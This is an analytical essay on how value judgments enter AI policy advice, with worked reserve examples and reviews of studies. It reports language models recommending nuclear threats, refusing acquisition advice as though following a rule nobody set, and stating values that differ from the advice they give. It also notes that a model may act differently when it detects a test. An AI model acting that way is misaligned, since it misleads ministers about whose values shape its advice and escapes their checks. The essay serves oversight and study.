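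Instability was part of the explanation. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, and 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from such prompts. A ministry that asked once could receive a nuclear recommendation that it wouldn't have received a minute later. But a model can give inconsistent answers and still favor one option. Over thousands of answers, DeepSeek recommended nuclear options more often than ERNIE did, a difference that chance can't explain.

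Risk attitude is harder to separate from goals because the benchmark doesn't set the chance that a threat will succeed or the value of what it would protect. A model that recommends a threat could be accepting a high risk of war for a small gain or a low risk for a large one. The added sentences don't help, since they both raised the stakes and drew attention to a particular option.

The differences between states may partly reflect goals that the models took from those states' own policies. In a sample of answers that the researchers read in detail, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan, in contrast, threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. Advice based on a state's existing doctrine could be useful to a government that wants to follow it, but a government reconsidering its doctrine would be advised to keep it. Jensen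 and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because there is no neutral standard to compare them with.

The two benchmarks also gave different results for the United States, which was among the states that received the most advice to use force in 2025 but received the fewest nuclear recommendations in 2026. The tests used different models and options, so neither supports a general claim about which countries AI would push toward war.

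The clearest sign of a shared goal came from the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons. Every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time, whichever state was asking. The states included Ukraine and South Korea, where some strategists argue that a bomb would make the country safer. The answer was the same for so many states and situations that it seems unlikely to have come only from predictions of sanctions or an attack, though these may have contributed. The models behaved as if they were following a rule against acquiring nuclear weapons. Many people would welcome that rule, but a government that asked only about its own security would not have set it.

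Refusals to join arms control agreements are weaker evidence about goals. The researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. In arms control, models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control may therefore have come from having only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" as options.

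### Whether better instructions solve the problem

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control escalation with simple changes. They adapted an earlier war game in which copies of one model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attacks. They used a small model from the French company Mistral, which they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. They ran the game ten times with each change.

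| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the answers | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Instruction to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57 percent |

Reducing randomness makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which makes its recommendations more stable but doesn't remove a leaning. In the 2025 benchmark, some models ran with randomness at its minimum and still differed in how often they recommended force. Telling the model what to aim for worked much better than giving it more information. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

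The most effective instruction gave the model a goal by telling it to think about de-escalation. The experiment therefore suggests that a short instruction can change the goal a model pursues, which is useful to a government that knows what it wants. But it doesn't show that the new advice was better. Elbaum and Panter note that the game didn't measure whether nations achieved their other objectives. A nation that gave up a province without a fight could have scored very well. In some crises, a credible threat may prevent a war that a peaceful gesture would invite, and a model with a standing instruction to de-escalate might not recommend the threat.

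Elbaum and Panter also think the alarm about escalation rests on tests of models not configured for the task. A defense ministry would add its own instructions and documents, and its staff would review the answers. Jensen and colleagues concede much of this. They designed their questions for comparison, not to imitate real use, and they left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They also lack human answers to the same scenarios, so no one knows whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often.

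These criticisms limit what the tests show about configured systems, but they don't show that such systems are safer. A ministry's instructions could also introduce a goal that no minister has approved, which is why Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately. The criticisms are much weaker for casual use. A British technology secretary who asked ChatGPT for policy advice was using the kind of off-the-shelf model that these experiments tested.

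## How hidden value judgments can be found and stated

Ministries, developers and the people who write the prompts can all put value judgments into AI advice without noticing. Researchers worked out ways to find and state such judgments long before language models existed. One of the earliest public tests of these methods was about police bullets.

### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point ones. They said the old bullets too often left a person able to shoot back, and that hollow-points would flatten on impact and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and other opponents replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. Both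 sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, helped to end the dispute. They noticed that everybody was arguing for or against particular bullets. Policymakers were therefore acting as amateur ballistics experts, and ballistics experts were making social policy. Hammond and Adelman divided the work differently:

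1. The policymakers named the effects that mattered to them. These were the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each effect.
3. The policymakers tried to agree on how much each effect should count.
4. Hammond and Adelman multiplied each rating by its weight and added up the results.

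Hammond was known for a way of finding people's weights, in which they judge a series of invented cases and a statistical analysis shows how much each feature influenced them. But the policymakers in Denver couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones:

Score = ⅓ × stopping power + ⅓ × safety from serious injury + ⅓ × safety of bystanders

The calculation led to a bullet that was more likely than the old one to stop a gunman, and less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the hollow-point the police had recommended. The City Council and all the other parties accepted it.

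This was possible because the ratings showed that stopping power depends mostly on how wide the entry wound is, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depend on how deeply the bullet penetrates. Both sides had argued as if a more effective bullet had to be more harmful.

### What the Denver method left unsettled

The new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so choosing it meant giving nothing up. Dawes points out that only eight bullets were worth considering. Every other bullet was worse than some rival on stopping power or harm and no better on the other, so any set of weights would have selected one of the eight. This makes the result more secure, but it also means that Denver was an easy case. In the reserve case, by contrast, the government cannot both keep its 10 billion and protect people from the crisis.

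Equal weights were also less neutral than they sound. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so giving each of the three effects a third of the weight put about two-thirds of it on avoiding harm. Suppose bullet A scores 90 for stopping power and 40 on each kind of safety, while bullet B scores 50 and 70. With three equal weights, B wins by 63 to 57. If the analyst treats the two kinds of safety as one, A wins by 65 to 60. The choice of how many effects to list can therefore change the answer even if the ratings stay the same and the weights stay equal. *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (Murphy and Morral, 2026) makes a related criticism of indices that add up a state's gun laws. Whether such an index counts every law equally or uses experts' weights, it assumes that the laws are interchangeable.

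The ratings also involved value judgments. Someone had to decide what counted as a "serious" injury, and an expert unsure about a wound has the same problem as a pathologist with a borderline slide. The list of effects didn't cover who gets shot, which may have mattered to the minority groups that opposed the change, but it was still much better than no list. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a National Bureau of Standards study from the same period, compared cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people, among other effects. A city can use such measurements to find the bullet most likely to stop a gunman, but if it chose on that basis alone, it would give no weight to bystanders.

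Somebody has to decide which disagreements are about facts. Mazur (1981) examined the "science court", a 1970s proposal to have scientists argue disputed facts in front of neutral judges. He thought that any other procedure for separating facts from values would also need a referee, and was disturbed by how little anyone knew about whether a referee could do the job. The two sides are usually hostile, and the referee can't force them to cooperate, although in Denver both sides accepted Hammond and Adelman's proposal. An AI adviser that sorted its own claims into facts and values would be acting as the referee of its own work.

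### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different assumptions to see whether the recommendation changes. The analyst first has to find where judgment enters the estimate, which is one of the questions that a guide to risk communication from the National Academies raises about any risk analysis. For the reserve, three of the assumptions appear in one formula, where *p* is the chance of the crisis, *w* is the weight on the neighbors' losses and *r* is the discount rate:

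Net benefit in billions = *p* × (120 + 80*w*) / (1 + *r*)^20 − 10

The analyst then changes one assumption, keeping the others at their original values, to find its break-even value, where the net benefit is zero. For the discount rate, this is (20 / 10)^(1/20) − 1, or 3.53 percent.

| Assumption | Original value | Break-even value | Do not build if it is | Range under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
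| Discount rate | 3.5 percent | 3.53 percent | Higher | 1.4 to 7 percent |
| Chance of the crisis | 10 percent | 9.95 percent | Lower | 5 to 15 percent |
| Weight on neighbors' losses | 1 | 0.99 | Lower | 0 to 2 |

Every break-even value lies well inside the range people defend, so the recommendation depends on all three assumptions. Better evidence might narrow the range of estimates for the chance of the crisis. However much evidence there is, the minister still has to decide how much weight to give her neighbors. She also has to choose the discount rate, insofar as it expresses a moral view.

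Risk attitude also has a break-even value. In Buchak's rule, the adviser raises the chance of a good outcome to a power, where 1 is risk-neutral and 2 gives the cautious, squared version. The reserve passes at any power above 0.995, so an adviser with even a slight taste for gambling would reject it.

The main weakness of changing one assumption at a time is that each break-even value depends on the other assumptions. The value of 0.99, for example, applies only at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. A minister who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that, at any discount rate, the reserve makes sense only if she is almost perfectly impartial between her own citizens and foreigners.

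| Discount rate | Lowest weight on neighbors' losses at which the reserve passes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 0.18 |
| 2 percent | 0.36 |
| 3 percent | 0.76 |
| 3.5 percent | 0.99 |
| 5 percent | 1.82 |

The range an analyst tests also matters. An adviser that tried only discount rates between 3 and 3.5 percent could truthfully report that the advice doesn't depend on the rate, and the minister would be worse informed than if the adviser had reported nothing.

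Exact weights are likely to matter more in choosing between policies than in the prediction studies that Dawes reviews. In several of those studies, psychologists combined test scores and ratings to predict things such as students' grades. Equal weights predicted better than the human judges did, and almost any weights with the right sign did reasonably well. Dawes explains that two different formulas usually rank cases in much the same way. If two features are unrelated, for example, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double will have a correlation of 0.80. But he says that this holds only when the features aren't negatively correlated. If their correlation is −0.8, the correlation between the two formulas is zero. The features of serious policy options tend to be negatively correlated, since an option that is worse than another in every respect usually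 drops out early. The options that protect more then cost more, so the weights decide which one wins.

### Conditional recommendations

Break-even values also help an adviser to write the conditional recommendations that Betz, the defender of careful hedging, would allow, because they show where each condition stops holding. With them, "build it" becomes:

> We recommend building the reserve if you judge the options by their average outcome, count your neighbors' losses in full and discount later losses at 3.5 percent a year. On these values, building is only slightly better than not building, because it costs 10 billion and prevents average losses worth 10.05 billion today. We estimate the chance of the crisis at 10 percent, but the evidence fits anything from 5 to 15 percent. With everything else the same, we would recommend not building if you think the chance is below 9.95 percent, if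 you discount at more than 3.53 percent, or if you count a billion lost abroad as less than 0.99 billion lost at home. The case for building is stronger if you would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. We considered only financial losses, and compared only building now with not building.

Two ministers who disagree about the reserve can tell from this whether they differ over the forecast or over the neighbors.

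The conditions have to be precise enough for somebody to reject. Everyone values security, so "If you value security, build the reserve" is in effect an unconditional recommendation to build. The order of the conditions can also matter, because a hurried reader may take the first set of values as the normal one. The paragraph above starts with the case for building, but an equally accurate version could begin, "Do not build the reserve unless you count your neighbors' losses almost in full."

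Conditions also tend to disappear as advice moves through a government. An official might shorten the paragraph to "the adviser narrowly supports building", and the cabinet would again be unaware of the value judgment behind the recommendation. Advisers can guard against this by putting the condition in the same sentence as the recommendation, so that anyone who cuts the condition has to rewrite the sentence.

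### Options that do acceptably under many assumptions

A sensitivity analysis starts from one set of assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for situations in which people can't agree on one. Analysts use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations that make an option fail, redesign the option to cope with them, and test it again. In a study of a Southern California water agency, they found that its long-term plan would do badly mainly if a large drop in rainfall coincided with other problems, such as climate change reducing the supply of imported water. The agency could then watch for those conditions without having to agree on how likely they were.

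A common way to compare options is by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same assumptions. A small regret comparison for the reserve could use discount rates of 1.5, 3.5 and 5 percent, chances of 5, 10 and 15 percent, and weights on the neighbors of 0 and 1, which gives 18 combinations. Suppose the government could also build a reserve half the size, which would cost half as much and prevent half the loss.

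| Option | Combinations in which it is best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full reserve | 6 | 7.7 billion |
| Half-size reserve | 0 | 6.1 billion |
| No reserve | 12 | 12.3 billion |

The half-size reserve is never the best choice, but it never falls as far short of the best as the other two can. A cabinet whose members disagree about the future and the neighbors might reasonably settle on it.

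It would still be making value judgments. Minimizing the largest regret leads to the half-size reserve, while choosing the option that is best in the most combinations leads to no reserve. The result also depends on who chose the combinations. Without the 1.5 percent discount rate, the largest regret from having no reserve falls to 5.1 billion. Having no reserve is then safer than the full reserve by this measure, although the half-size reserve still does best.

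A deeper problem arises when the combinations include different values as well as different forecasts. The regret of 12.3 billion is a loss as judged by someone who counts the neighbors fully, and the 7.7 billion is a loss as judged by someone who ignores them. Comparing the two assumes that a billion means the same on both views, which the people who hold them may not accept. Analysts can avoid this by separating values from forecasts, with one table for each weight. This makes the method less appealing, because the cabinet then has to choose between the tables.

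### Mapping whole pathways

All of these methods depend on people knowing what they value before they see the results. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's group on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch think people often don't. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people can't properly judge a goal until they know what reaching it would involve. A country might adopt a strict limit on warming and then learn that the cheapest way to meet it is to grow energy crops on land that now produces food. Some of its citizens would then want a different method, and others a different limit.

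In 2015 Edenhofer and Kowarsch proposed that experts act as mapmakers. Experts and interested groups first identify the goals and values in dispute. The experts then work out several complete pathways, including some that reflect rival values, and describe each one's costs, results and side effects. The public and its representatives debate the pathways and may revise their goals. After a government has followed a pathway for a while, the experts compare what happened with what they expected and revise their map of the pathways.

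For the reserve, one pathway might be a national stockpile, which a rival might mistake for war preparations. Another might be a store shared with the neighbors, which costs less but gives them a say in when to open it. A third might rely on early warning and emergency loans. A minister who first wanted the cheapest protection might learn that the shared store would bring regular contact with a hostile government, and decide that she valued this contact more than the savings. She could not have learned this from a table of break-even values, because the formula didn't include contact with the rival.

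The people who map the policy pathways have a lot of power, since hardly anyone will debate a pathway they leave out. Governments also care about what the map shows. In 2014, when Edenhofer was co-chair, government delegates cut charts of emissions by country income group from the IPCC's summary for policymakers. A full IPCC assessment takes years, and language models could make the work much faster, but a model biased toward modern-sounding options would probably include more of them.

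### Testing an AI adviser with different stated values

An official's staff can test an AI adviser without access to its training data or internal numbers. They make the same request several times, state one value differently each time, and see whether the advice changes when it should.

They first need a problem to which they know the answer. The original reserve case is a bad choice because a rounding error would change the recommendation. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the margins are wide enough to prevent this.

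| Values stated in the request | Reserve's worth today | Advice that should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome, everyone's losses count equally, 2 percent a year | 13.5 billion | Build |
| As above, but 5 percent a year | 7.5 billion | Do not build |
| As in the first row, but only losses at home count | 8.1 billion | Do not build |
| As in the first row, but spend no more than 8 billion this year | 13.5 billion | Do not build |
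| As in the first row, but the request comes from another ministry | 13.5 billion | Build |

The last row tests whether the advice stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, as it should. Staff should put each version to the model in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and vary the order of the options. They should also repeat each version, perhaps 20 times. A model that chose at random would recommend building at least 14 times out of 20 about 6 percent of the time, so 14 recommendations to build are only weak evidence that the model favors building, while 19 are strong evidence.

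If the advice doesn't change when it should, the model may be following its own priorities or may have made an arithmetic error. Staff can tell which by asking for the calculation alone. A model that correctly calculates 7.5 billion and still recommends spending 10 billion is relying on something other than the values staff gave it. Leading models seem able to apply a stated discount rate to a short question, so staff should also try this in a long briefing.

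The same approach can reveal what values a model assumes when staff don't specify any. Staff raise the cost of the reserve until the model stops recommending it. If the model recommends the reserve at up to 20 billion when the crisis could strike at once, but only up to 13.5 billion when it could strike only in 20 years, it is acting as if it used a discount rate of 2 percent a year. Staff could find the weight it gives to neighboring countries by moving part of the loss across the border and repeating the exercise. They would need more than one such limit, because a limit of 13.5 billion alone could result from a low discount rate or from risk aversion.

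Passing the test shows only that a model follows the values someone thought to state. The model might also behave differently if it detected that the questions were a test. Because the weight a model gives each value can change with the writing task, staff should run the test on real cabinet papers and briefings.

### Why a model's own list of values is not enough

It would be quicker to ask the adviser which values it used. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether the values that models state match the advice they give. The study collected 4,941 requests for advice, mostly about everyday personal dilemmas. For each request, a model first rated whether advice to that person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition. It also wrote the advice, once directly and once after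 reasoning in four steps. Another AI system then judged which values the advice encouraged.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the four models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random ratings. Reasoning before answering lowered the score by about 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power in its reasoning but not in its advice.

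The scores probably make the gap look larger than it is. The researchers averaged the results for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage", giving a rare rating as much weight as a common one. Suppose that in 98 of 100 cases a model says it should encourage kindness, and that its advice also encourages kindness in 98 cases, but the two exceptions are not the same cases. The statements and the advice agree in 96 cases, yet the score is below 0.5. This may explain why kindness toward others, which GPT-4o endorsed often, scored little better than chance. On another measure in the same study, GPT-4o's stated and shown positions differed by an average of only a third of a step per value, where one step is the distance from "encourage" to "neutral". A short answer also can't express a position on all ten values.

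Even a moderate gap means a model's list can't replace a check of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues had a second system correct GPT-4o's reasoning, which hardly improved the match. Having the system rewrite the finished advice instead raised the score from 0.45 to 0.58. The same kind of AI judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, which may have inflated the score, but human readers also preferred the rewritten versions in about two-thirds of the comparisons where they had a preference. The study covered personal advice rather than government policy, and none of the ten values resembled a discount rate.

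Even an accurate list of an AI adviser's values would be of limited use to a minister. If the adviser truthfully says that it cares about thrift, security and neighboring countries, she still can't tell whether it would favor spending 10 billion, because she doesn't know how much weight it gives each value.

People can't reliably report their own weights either, so psychologists infer them from decisions. In a study by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, 81 British judges made bail decisions in 41 invented cases that varied in nine ways, such as the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven cases appeared twice, so the researchers could see how consistent each judge was. A ministry could ask its AI adviser about 41 invented reserves in the same way. Varying many features at once might reveal an influence nobody had thought to test, such as a preference for options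 containing the word "resilience".

### Choosing how a model reads the evidence

Values can also enter before the adviser compares any options, when someone decides how it will read the evidence. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of Cambridge University, used four methods to look for themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI.

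| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five human experts reading closely | The standard of depth for the comparison |
| A statistical program that finds words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
| A customized GPT-4 that followed a written protocol, with analysts developing the themes | 713 labels with quotations, which the analysts grouped into 12 themes |
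| A program that sent each document to a GPT model automatically | 473 labels with quotations, and 57 overlapping themes that the researchers reduced to 9 |

All four methods found the same main subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts noticed unstated assumptions and connections in the documents, and the AI models missed important context. The statistical program was the cheapest but gave an analyst little to check. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, because the choice depends on how much speed, cost, depth and human control matter.

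The automatic method needed human judgment too. The program analyzed each document separately, so the researchers had to write rules for merging its 57 themes. Turobov and Coyle conclude that whoever writes these rules decides which themes exist. A minister who reads nine themes can't see what other sets were possible. If the documents had been about the reserve, one rule might have combined hunger and power cuts under "resilience", while another might have kept hunger separate and put it first.

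Some of these choices depend on skill, and a bad merger could simply be an error. The comparison also can't show how good the experts were, because their work was the standard. But Turobov and Coyle's remedy applies widely. They published the protocol and treat it as a governance document. It sets out the model's role, the steps, and a rule that every label must come with a quotation, so someone who objects to a theme can find the instruction that produced it.

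### Objections to stating value judgments

A briefing on the reserve could involve hundreds of value judgments, from the definition of a crisis to the choice of money as the measure, which is too many for a minister to read. The adviser can list only those that would reverse the recommendation if replaced by a view that somebody in the debate holds. When the recommended spending is better by a wide margin, the list may be empty. The list is longest in cases like the reserve, where changing almost any judgment changes the recommendation. In those cases, the adviser can start by saying that the options are nearly equal on its original assumptions.

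Critics can rightly reply that deciding which judgments to list is itself a value judgment. Rudner raised a similar problem when he argued that a scientist who reports only a probability still has to accept that the probability is correct. A dishonest adviser could disclose four harmless choices and leave out the one that matters, and the minister might trust the advice more than if the adviser had disclosed nothing. No list can rule this out by itself. But a government can let people other than the list's author add to it, by publishing the calculation in a form that the opposition, a neighboring state or a rival company's model can rerun with different values. Mazur's worry about referees would remain, but people would no longer have to trust the referee completely.

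Openness may also reduce trust in the adviser. In online experiments that Kevin Elliott and colleagues published in 2017, people read about a scientist who assessed the chemical bisphenol A or recommended a policy on it. They found preliminary evidence that scientists who acknowledge their values can seem less credible, although the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the conclusion went against those values. Some loss of trust would be appropriate, since a minister who learns that her adviser counted foreigners fully has a reason to rely less on the recommendation to "build it". The loss would be harmful if she also distrusted the 10 percent forecast, which didn't depend on that choice.

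Disclosure can even make decisions worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. But those people knew only that the advice was biased, and couldn't work out by how much. A minister who has a break-even value can work this out by comparing 0.99 with her own view of how much the neighbors' losses should count. Neither experiment tested whether ministers would do so.

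The Denver case suggests another drawback, which is that settling the weights first can delay a decision. The police, their opponents and the City Council all accepted the same bullet without agreeing on how much each effect should count. If Hammond and Adelman had insisted on that agreement first, the argument might have continued for years. When an option is acceptable on everybody's values, it may be better to say so and leave the differences alone. But an adviser has to try the different values to establish that such an option exists, and a cabinet needs to see which ones the adviser tried in order to check the claim.

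## Who should make the value judgments

An adviser can state every value judgment behind its advice and still leave open who should have made them. For the reserve, those judgments could fall to the minister, her officials, the company that developed the model, or the model itself.

### The argument for accountable officials

The most common answer is that accountable officials should choose. An accountable official is a person in public office who must answer for a decision, and whom voters, a parliament or a superior can remove or overrule for it. The argument has three premises:

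1. These choices bind the public.
2. People who make binding choices for the public should have to answer to it.
3. Neither a language model nor its developer answers to that public.

Political theorists have the same worry about human experts. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos, 2023) describes their argument that a policy decision is democratically right when it responds to the values of the people the policymaker represents. The scientists who advise the policymaker may not share those values, and voters didn't choose these scientists or the people who train language models.

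A cabinet can't reject a choice it doesn't know about, so its freedom to reject advice is a weak objection to the first premise. If the adviser gives the neighbors full weight without saying so and ministers follow its advice, taxpayers must pay the 10 billion whether or not they share that view. They can't opt out of the reserve the way an investor can leave an adviser whose attitude to risk she dislikes.

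The choices also affect people who have no vote. The neighbors stand to lose 80 billion, and many victims of a crisis in 20 years are not yet born. Officials answer to neither group, so they have little incentive to give much weight to their interests. The argument gives officials a better claim to choose than a model has, but it doesn't show that they will choose fairly.

The second premise is too strong. Democracies let judges and central bankers make binding choices, and deliberately make these officials hard to remove. In Britain, though, the finance minister sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that should meet it, and Parliament could change the arrangement. So accountable people needn't make every choice themselves, but they should authorize whoever makes the rest and be able to withdraw that authority.

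Officials already leave many value judgments to civil servants and economists. The political scientist Sheila Jasanoff, whose work Roussos discusses, called American expert committees a "fifth branch" of government. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency asked scientists only whether a pesticide was safe, but they also considered what farmers would use instead and what a ban would mean for later cases. Jasanoff found that such committees seldom explained their recommendations in detail or discussed alternatives.

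Ministers can also leave such choices to a committee, and it is a fault if the committee hides them. Committees differ from models, though, because a parliament can call an economist to a hearing and ask why she chose a number. When two economists recommended Britain's new discount rate, they published their reasons and a minister confirmed the rate. No official has confirmed the rate that a language model uses when nobody specifies one.

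A developer answers to some people, including its shareholders, the courts and its customers. A government that dislikes a model's advice can cancel the contract, but this gives it power only over faults that officials notice. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, point out that most technical expertise is in private firms, whose engineers make detailed design decisions. They warn that governments may unintentionally hand policy questions to private systems. One of their principles is that designers should preserve flexibility wherever possible instead of fixing values. For an AI adviser, that would make the discount rate a setting the ministry can see and change, rather than a default the model learned in training.

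### Whether officials are fit to choose

Even if all three premises hold, officials may choose badly. In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A minister deciding on the reserve faces the same incentives. This is a problem for the argument, because the need to answer to voters makes her short-sighted.

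A developer could correct for this by training its model to give the future more weight than ministers do, but nobody could then tell when the correction had gone too far. The training might also bring in other opinions, as happened when Fulay and colleagues asked models to act on people's long-term interests. A more open remedy is for officials to commit to a rule before they know which projects it will favor. For example, a cabinet that adopts one discount rate for all projects can't easily raise it to get rid of an inconvenient reserve.

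Committing to values in advance also limits self-serving choices. Otherwise, a minister whose constituency would get the warehouses might give more weight to the neighbors' interests just to keep the warehouses out. However, Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that people may revise their values once they see the consequences, so the cabinet could test its values on a few past or invented decisions before adopting them.

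Officials may also approve a default without understanding it. Economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea showed in 2001 that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, most of them kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the company had picked. A minister who signs a form with "weight on foreign losses: 1" already filled in has formally made a value judgment, but she may have given it no thought. It would be better to leave the box empty and tell her that the reserve fails at any weight below 0.99, so that she has to choose a weight and knows what depends on it.

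These problems don't give a model or its developer a better claim to make the value judgments, but they show that officials need to do more than sign off on a recommendation.

### The broker, the advocate and the adviser with endorsed values

How much officials have to decide depends on the adviser's role. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists, which Roussos explains with Pielke's example of someone looking for a restaurant. A "pure scientist" hands over research on nutrition. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is. An "issue advocate" tries to get the person to eat at a particular place. An "honest broker" gives the person information about all the relevant restaurants to help them choose.

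Pielke thinks the two more detached roles suit decisions where people agree on values and uncertainty is low. The decision about the reserve meets neither condition. He accepts open advocacy from scientists who feel strongly about an issue, but opposes "stealth" advocacy, in which they present a political preference as science. An AI system that recommends the reserve without mentioning the weight given to the neighbors has the same effect as a stealth advocate, even if nobody intended it.

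In *Democratic Values*, the philosopher Schroeder proposes a role for scientists that isn't on Pielke's list: when they have to rely on values, they should base their main results on those of the public or its representatives. Scientists could add an analysis based on other values in an appendix.

Schroeder developed this proposal because he thinks transparency often fails. His example is the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study, which reported that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11 percent of the world's disease burden. The researchers had discounted future years of health and given extra weight to the middle years of life. Without those two choices, the share fell from 10.5 to 5.6 percent. The researchers disclosed both choices and published the second figure, but they stated their headline finding without mentioning that it depended on those choices. Schroeder counts more than ten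 value judgments that noticeably affected the study. He thinks an ordinary reader has almost no chance of working out how they interact, so disclosure may only give her a reason to distrust the result.

The table compares what three of these roles would require of an AI system.

| Role | What the system would have to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest broker | Look for options the minister hasn't mentioned, and show which values favor each | It may omit an option, or offer too many to consider |
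| Open advocate | Recommend one option and state the goal and values it is arguing for | Every ministry that uses the model may hear only one side |
| Adviser with endorsed values | Apply values from a named public source, and show what other values would lead to | The source may be out of date, or may not cover the question |

An honest broker has to raise options beyond the ones it is asked about. If a government asks whether to build the reserve, the broker would also bring up building one half the size or sharing one with neighboring countries.

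Advocacy works in a courtroom because someone argues the other side. A ministry could copy this by using one AI system to argue for the reserve and another to argue against it. If both run on the same model, they may share assumptions that neither challenges, such as that all losses can be measured in money.

An adviser with endorsed values needs somebody to find out what the public values. Schroeder suggests surveys, referendums or deliberating groups of citizens. Officials would then "filter" out illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and "launder" values that rest on false beliefs. If a voter opposes the reserve only because she thinks the crisis has a 1 percent chance, an adviser could reasonably work out what she would want at 10 percent. Filtering is harder because whoever does it has to take a side. Some people think that giving foreigners no weight is a prejudice, while others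 think it is what a government owes its citizens. Schroeder also leaves open which population counts when a study matters to several countries, and the result for the reserve depends on the answer.

He considers the alternative of giving each person results based on their own values, but thinks this is usually impractical. A language model could make it much easier. He also fears that if each side has its own science, people will attribute every disagreement to values and stop noticing errors. That objection still applies when the analysis is easy to produce. If each minister in a cabinet had a personal adviser, the ministers would have no shared figure to debate.

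A cabinet can use the broker and the adviser with endorsed values in sequence. Before it has chosen its values, it needs the broker to set out the options and their consequences. Once it has chosen, it can ask the adviser for a recommendation based on those values.

### What developers' rules cover

At present, developers decide much of how a model handles contested questions. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, to describe significant views fairly, and not to steer users toward an agenda. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed and generally not to volunteer opinions on controversial political issues, much as most professionals who deal with the public don't. Both companies make an exception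 for matters they consider settled, such as whether slavery is wrong or the Earth is round.

Publishing these rules is an advantage because critics can read them and argue with them. But the rules work best on topics that everyone recognizes as political. A model that handles abortion carefully may not treat a 3.5 percent discount rate as political, because it looks like arithmetic. Under these rules, a company also decides which questions are settled.

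A rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it, because training can teach other things at the same time. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) studied the preference data that developers use in post-training. Each item contains a request, an answer that a person or an AI system preferred, and one that they rejected. The researchers combined four widely used collections and had a language model label the values that each answer expressed. They chose 15 values, such as empathy, honesty and creativity, and built a training set for each in which the preferred answer always expressed that value. They then trained eight open models on each set.

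Training for one value also brought out others. For example, models trained for justice expressed fairness more often. Training for each value made the models' language more empathetic and more validating toward the user. Models trained for honesty or empathy refused harmful requests more often. Training for creativity made models refuse them less often, and had a larger effect than training for deception or violence. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

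Arora and colleagues infer that models also learn unintended values from ordinary preference data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, because they selected examples to favor one value at a time. In the original datasets, the values often appear in both preferred and rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair expressed empathy, people or AI systems preferred it 47 percent of the time, and for honesty the figure was 45 percent. Training on the original data could therefore have little net effect on these values, or even weaken them. The labels were also unreliable for some values. Human annotators found empathy in only 38 percent of the sampled answers labeled as expressing it.

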